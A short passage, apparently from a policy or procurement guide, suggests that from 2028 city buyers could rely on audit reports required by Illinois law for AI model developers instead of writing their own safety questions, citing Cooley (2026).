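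From 2028, buyers can rely mostly on the audits that Illinois law requires. Cooley (2026) describes these audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. A city could ask each bidder for the published audit report on its model's developer and have a shared team read it, without writing any safety questions of its own.
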